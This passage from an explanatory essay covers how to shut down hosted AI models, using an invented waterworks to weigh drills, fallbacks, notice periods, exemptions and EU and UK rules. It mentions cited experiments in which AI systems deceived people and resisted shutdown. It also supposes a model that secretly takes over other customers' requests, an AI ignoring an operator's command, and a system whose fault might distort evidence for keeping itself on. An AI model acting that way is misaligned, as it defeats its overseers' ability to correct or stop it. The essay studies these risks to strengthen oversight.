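In a full drill, the crew turns off the AI and runs the plant without it for a shift, and in later drills for several days. Somebody records when the alarm sounded, when the operator responded and when correctly treated water reached the filters. If T is 7 hours instead of 4 hours 45 minutes, the tank needs another 1,125 m³ of water, or the crew needs more practice.

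Drills can't test everything, however well they are timed. Managers will hold most of them in mild weather, because it would be wrong to risk the town's water in a storm. The crew also knows it can turn the AI back on if things go badly. A drill usually removes only the AI, while a real power cut may also disable the sensors and telephones. If a vendor withdraws a model from a hundred plants at once, the experienced operator who helped at the last drill may be busy elsewhere.

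Staff can practise some of this indirectly. Engineers can replay the sensor readings from an old storm on a simulator, and the laboratory can make storm water in jars, as Qiu and colleagues did with Decatur's. Managers can also hold some drills at night without warning the shift.

Even a perfect drill record can show only that the fallback often works, not that it almost always does. A plant that holds four drills a year and passes all of them for five years has 20 successes, but a fallback that fails 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 20.

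### Small utilities, hidden faults and false alarms

Limits, watchdogs and bumpless transfer are cheap because they are mostly programming in a controller that the plant already owns. If a utility with 3,000 customers pays an engineer $15,000 for this work, the one-time cost is $5 per customer. An extra operator at $90,000 a year would cost each customer $30 every year, and a bigger tank may cost more still, so a small utility may object that it can't afford every measure.

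The cost of a fallback is part of the cost of using AI. A utility that can't pay for a crew or a tank can spend less by letting the AI advise while an operator sets the doses. It loses some of the savings, but the operator stays in practice and the plant keeps running if the AI disappears. CISA and its partners also tell infrastructure operators to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before they buy AI.

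Another objection is that the fallback can fail too. A standby controller may sit idle for months with a fault that nobody sees. Suppose such a fault appears on average once in ten years and only a test reveals it. With one test a year, each fault stays hidden for six months on average, so the standby is broken about

0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent

of the time. An automatic test every month cuts that to about 0.4 per cent.

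Tests don't help if the AI and the fallback share a weakness. If both rely on the same turbidity sensor, mud on its lens gives both a false reading. In the design by Nesti and colleagues, the AI and its fallback run on the same chip, which saves space in a rover, but a broken chip could disable both. A waterworks has room for a separate controller and a second sensor.

False alarms are harder to deal with. CISA and its partners warn that they can distract operators, stop a plant unnecessarily and cause accidents. Suppose the AI chooses 105,000 doses a year, two of them bad, and a check on those doses wrongly flags one good dose in 2,000. The crew then gets about 53 false alarms a year and two real ones. If each alarm sets off a full handover and calls in a second operator, somebody will soon turn the check off.

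The plant can avoid this by responding in stages. When a dose looks odd but is within the limits, the controller could keep the last accepted dose and ask the operator to check. It would hand over only if nobody answered within 15 minutes or the next dose looked odd too. It would still hand over immediately if the AI stopped responding or sent a dose far outside the limits. A few of these handovers will also prove needless, but each gives the crew an unannounced drill, and the plant can record how long the takeover took.

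## How a shutdown order can limit the harm it causes

A plant can prepare to lose its AI, but the company that hosts the model and the officials who may give the company orders decide how suddenly that happens. They choose how much of the service to stop, whom to warn, and who may keep using the AI a little longer.

### Measures short of a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a think-tank paper, set out most of these choices almost three years before the AI Kill Switch Act. It describes what a developer can do when a model proves dangerous after release, and sorts the measures into five groups. The table applies these measures to the invented waterworks, assuming that its dosing AI runs on a hosted model.

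| Measure | Examples | Effect on the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | block an account, or serve only customers on an approved list | none, if it stays on the right side of the list |
| Limit frequency | cap the number of requests an hour | none, if the cap is above 12 |
| Restrict capabilities | filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, stop it setting its own sub-goals | depends on what the dosing software uses |
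| Restrict uses | ban high-stakes applications, cut off outside tools | may lose its dosing AI completely |
| Shut down | withdraw the model, cut the power to its computers, destroy it | loses its dosing AI, perhaps for good |

A cap on requests can block a dangerous use of a model without disrupting an essential one. The waterworks asks for a dose every five minutes, so a cap of 20 requests an hour wouldn't affect it, but an agent that needs thousands of requests an hour to attack a network would be nearly useless. A ban on high-stakes uses would affect the waterworks as much as a shutdown, even though it sounds milder. Shortening the text a model can take in can also cause harm that is easy to miss, because any request longer than the new limit fails.

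All of this requires the provider to control access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their measures are largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download.

An order under the British amendment could do needless harm by shutting down a whole data centre instead of one program. *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, from the financial technology site A-Team Insight, points out that the dangerous program may still be running in another region. Stopping only that program is more proportionate but harder, because the operators have to know where it runs and what else relies on it.

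### Why companies may hesitate

O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more services depend on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because its output was offensive, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many services to rely on it, and the same was true of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

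These withdrawals can't show how a company would treat a model that a thousand hospitals had used for years. A company might hesitate because withdrawing its model loses revenue, may lead to lawsuits, and may drive customers away for good. If a less careful competitor keeps a similar model on sale, the competitor gains from the withdrawal.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that contracts could warn customers that the developer may restrict the model, and could exempt emergencies from uptime guarantees. They also suggest that developers could share the losses from a forced withdrawal through a mutual insurance club, as shipowners do for accidents at sea. The club would need rules to keep insured members from neglecting safety.

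Officials may also hesitate to order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that leaders are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they know that society can cope with the damage. He is writing about catastrophes, but the point also applies to a single waterworks. Advance notice and fallbacks protect the town, and they also make it more credible that officials would order the shutdown, much as resolution plans were meant to make it more credible that regulators would let a large bank fail.

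### Moving customers to an older model

Under a proposal called safe fallback, the provider would repair the suspect model while sending customers' requests to a weaker one that people have more reason to trust. Regulators would require providers to prepare and test the switch beforehand, much as hospitals must have backup power. At the hypothetical waterworks, takeover time might fall from 20 hours to a few minutes.

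The older model may share the flaw, however, because a company often builds its models in similar ways. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that secretly takes over other customers' requests to get more computing power. The company shuts it down and refuses to bring back earlier models until it knows whether they would do the same.

Suppose again that engineers see a 50 per cent chance of a misbehaving AI doing $50 million of harm. If there is one chance in five that the older model has the same fault, the expected harm of switching to it is

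0.2 × 0.5 × $50 million = $5 million,

compared with $800,000 for doing without AI while the slow crew takes over. The older model is the better choice only if the chance of a shared fault is below 3.2 per cent. In the earlier example of a fault that engineers merely suspected, the expected harm of leaving the AI on was $500,000. There the older model beats having no AI even if it certainly has the same fault. It is therefore a sensible fallback for a suspected defect, but a risky one for a model that is already misbehaving, unless somebody has tested it for that fault.

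The provider may also lack the computers to serve everyone with the older model. Suppose that model normally handles a tenth of all requests and can handle twice as many at short notice. It can then take on only a ninth of the requests that the newer, suspect model was answering. If waterworks, hospitals and similar services make up a twentieth of all requests, the older model can serve them all, but only if the provider has decided in advance to put them first. The provider could also run the older model on the suspect model's computers, unless the order has cut their power.

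Finally, the plant's software may not work with the older model. If it returns an error, the watchdog timer would detect the missing dose. It would be worse for the software to accept a plausible dose from a model that nobody has tested on this river. The provider should therefore announce the switch, and the plant should treat the older model like any new one, using it only for advice until staff have checked it. A plant that compares the two models' doses every month would be ready sooner.

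The older model also has to remain available. Vendors now retire models after a year or two, so a rule on safe fallback would have to stop them from retiring the last trusted model until its successor is equally trusted.

### How much notice to give

Notice reduces the harm from withdrawal, but it also leaves a suspect AI running. Let h be the chance per hour that it does serious harm, L the size of that harm, and c, as before, the harm per hour once the plant's buffer has run out. Each extra hour of notice saves c and has an expected cost of h × L, so it is worth giving as long as

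h < c ÷ L.

At the waterworks with the slow crew, c is $100,000 and L is $50 million, so the limit is 0.2 per cent an hour. The crew needs 20 hours and the tanks hold 12 hours of water, so 8 hours' notice is enough, and any more would add risk without saving anything.

In the first case, researchers discover a defect that can make a model recommend a dangerous dose after a rare sensor error. Engineers put the chance of serious harm at 0.1 per cent a day, or about 0.004 per cent an hour. At that rate, eight hours of notice costs about $17,000 and saves $800,000. With 30 hours of notice, even the plant that had scrapped its controllers and kept only six hours of water could be ready, at an expected cost of about $63,000 instead of $3 million. Officials could allow several days and use the time to find the plants that nobody had thought of.

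Now suppose the AI has ignored an operator's command and is already raising the dose. If the chance of serious harm is 10 per cent an hour, giving an hour of notice adds $5 million in expected harm and saves $100,000. The official should stop the AI at once and send help to the town.

Nobody can measure h precisely, but an official only has to judge whether it is above or below the limit of 0.2 per cent. Both of these cases are far from the limit, and cases near it are harder to judge. The formula also leaves out harm the model does elsewhere. If the same model is breaking into banks, a waterworks may have to stop using it even if it doses the water correctly.

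Some failures happen too fast for anyone to give notice. In 2012, the American firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in less than an hour because of a fault in its trading software. For accidents in which AI systems interact faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers that are easy to reset. If an AI is deliberately working against its operators, he wants people to authorise a planned series of increasingly severe measures, because the system may adapt to each one. These range from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems to shutting down power supplies. If officials might cut the power, a waterworks needs a fallback that works without its usual electricity supply.

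People who are misusing the model also learn from a public warning that they have a few hours left. The provider can block the dangerous capability immediately and let the rest of the service run until the deadline. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers contact safety-critical customers first, while an email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers.

### Whom to disconnect first

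When plants share staff, the order in which their AIs are disconnected affects the total loss. In the earlier example of two waterworks that share a crew, the second lost $2.8 million because it had to wait 20 hours for help. Keeping its AI running until the crew is free would cut that loss by $2 million, to $800,000, the same as the first plant's. By the rule above, the delay is worth the risk if the AI's chance of doing serious harm there is below 0.2 per cent an hour.

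A provider that has some time could stop accepting new customers and start by cutting off the existing ones who create the most danger, such as those running agents with free access to the internet. It could then cut off ordinary businesses, and finally essential services, each as soon as its fallback was running.

### Exemptions for essential services

An exemption lets some customers keep using the AI after everyone else has lost access. It protects people from the withdrawal, but it leaves a suspect system running where a failure would do the most harm.

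*Deployment corrections* uses three hypothetical incidents to show when it is reasonable to exempt some customers from a restriction. In the first, people use a model's agents to destabilise a small country and steal trade secrets. The company caps requests from everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services and energy companies. The exemption works because the danger comes from other users.

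In the second case, attackers have learned to word requests so that the model gives out dangerous information. The company considers letting its approved customers keep access but decides that the attackers could break into their accounts, so it cuts off everyone.

In the third case, the model takes over other customers' requests. An automatic limit suspends the service at night for all but a few essential users. About 15 per cent of the answers those users receive still have nothing to do with their questions, until staff work out what is happening and shut the model down completely. If a waterworks had been among those users, it would have received about two meaningless doses an hour.

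An exemption from a shutdown order is much safer when the danger comes from who is using the model than when it comes from the model itself. If officials don't yet know which it is, they could let a waterworks keep the AI only as an adviser, with an operator approving each chemical dose and the controller still enforcing its limits. The operators would still get the AI's warnings, and they would have a chance to stop a bad dose.

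Exemptions also reward plants that dismissed the crews who could run them without AI, because those plants keep their AI while plants that paid for a practised crew lose theirs on the first day. An exempted plant should have to rebuild its fallback by a fixed date, and the exemption should end as soon as the fallback works. The FDA's experience with Sun Pharma suggests that officials should also publish each exemption and test what the exempted plant produces.

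### A register of who depends on what

All of this requires the provider and the government to know who uses the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer can identify its own paying customers fairly easily, but may not know who uses the products those customers build.

A useful register entry would briefly list the plant, the model, every company in between, what the AI does, the takeover time, the buffer time, the date of the last drill and a 24-hour telephone number. An official could use the two times to work out how many hours of notice each plant needs. A-Team Insight recommends that firms keep similar inventories, map what depends on each AI system and assess the side effects of stopping it.

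The register would have drawbacks. A list of waterworks that can't run without a certain model would also help attackers choose targets, so each sector's regulator might hold its own part and share it only in an emergency. Entries would go out of date whenever a supplier changed models, and the register would miss plants that use AI without their managers' knowledge. Even an incomplete register would be better than searching for customers after the order has been signed.

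### When to restore access

The company that loses its model and the customers who use it need to know the conditions for restoring it. O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing before a model returns to service, ideally with outside auditors, and an extremely high bar for restoring one that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher warns that people must remove the threat before they relax the measures that contain it, because a hostile system might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, say that even a worldwide halt to dangerous AI work should be reversible once safety is assured.

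An order could set a date on which officials must review it and justify keeping it. If the order expired automatically instead, a dangerous model might return to service because somebody missed a deadline. A required review avoids that and also keeps a temporary order from becoming permanent through neglect.

Essential services do not always need to get the AI back first. A crew that has run its plant well by hand for a week can probably manage another week with little harm. If ordinary customers get the AI back during that time, any remaining fault may show up where it does much less damage. A plant whose crew is exhausted should get the AI back sooner.

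Staff must also deal with whatever the AI did before it stopped. An opinion piece in Gulf News points out that if an agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, the payment may still go through after the agent stops. At a waterworks, an order for the wrong chemical or a pumping schedule for the next morning could also still take effect. The piece also advises businesses to agree beforehand on who may approve a restart.

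### Who judges a claim that shutdown would do harm

A vendor that says its model is too important to switch off may be right, but it also earns money from the model. A water company may exaggerate the time its staff would need to take over from the AI in order to win an exemption, or understate that time so that the regulator doesn't make the company hire operators. The official who wants to order a shutdown also has a personal stake, since a disaster caused by an AI left running could end their career.

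The process for pausing clinical trials is one model for a shutdown order. In 2020 several companies paused trials of Covid-19 treatments and vaccines when participants fell ill. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the company tells the regulator and an independent safety board, and either the company or the board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to restart, and the regulator can accept its advice or ask for more information. This process can be slow. For example, AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to resume one trial.

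A similar board for AI could include water engineers, doctors and computer scientists with no stake in the vendor. It couldn't meet while a pump was overdosing a town's water, so it would have to do most of its work beforehand. Each plant would file its takeover time, measured in a drill that an inspector watched, and the board would decide how much notice the plant should get when notice was possible. An operator who first mentioned a danger when the order came would have to support the claim with evidence an official could check quickly, such as the level in the tank.

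Someone also has to decide whether the system keeps running while the facts are unclear. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is to pause the activity unless staff establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A waterworks with 12 hours of stored water could follow the same rule without harming anyone, but one that had to add treatment chemicals continuously and had only a ten-minute buffer could not.

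The AI system's own assessment should not decide whether it stays on. An AI that schedules the pumps may produce the best forecast of how long the water will last, but whatever fault led officials to consider a shutdown could also have distorted that forecast. Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which AI systems deceived people and resisted being shut down. These don't show that a dosing model would give a false figure for the water in a tank, but they are a reason not to let any system supply the deciding evidence for keeping itself on. A second copy of the model probably has the same fault, so its forecast would be no more reliable. An operator can instead estimate how long the water will last by reading the tank's gauge and dividing the remaining volume by the flow rate.

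### What Europe requires and Britain advises

The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closest to making some of these measures law. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 15 requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists backup or fail-safe plans as one possible way to achieve this but does not require them.

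The act doesn't say whether a safe state has to be safe only for the machinery or also for the town that needs the water. It also may not treat such a system as high-risk. Its high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but its introductory text describes these components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. A vendor could argue that an AI that sets the everyday coagulant dose runs the plant rather than protecting it, and so isn't a safety component.

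These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July delayed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including water supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had done things nobody had authorised. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that an earlier NCSC document had warned that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions.

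The August advice begins with how much autonomy an agent needs. The operator should write down what the agent may do and what it must never do, but should not rely on instructions alone. The agent should run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that controls which networks and machines it can reach, and should have its own identity and only the passwords its task requires. For riskier uses, named people should be responsible for the agent and watch it in real time. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the agency as saying that an organisation "should always be able to 'pull the plug'". That may mean cutting the agent off from the network and from the computers that run its model, as well as stopping its program.

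The NCSC grades network restrictions on a four-level scale, from unrestricted access to no access, where the model runs locally. A waterworks with no network access would be hard to attack through its AI. But because only the waterworks could reach the model, a government would have to send its shutdown order there and trust the operators to obey.

The measures that Turner and Infosecurity Magazine report are for containing and stopping an agent, and don't include a fallback for the people who rely on it. One suggestion from the NCSC would still help with that. It says organisations may want to run autonomous agents in office hours at first, when more people are there to watch, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. A waterworks could add its own condition and leave the AI in charge overnight only after the night shift had shown that it could run the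 plant without the AI.
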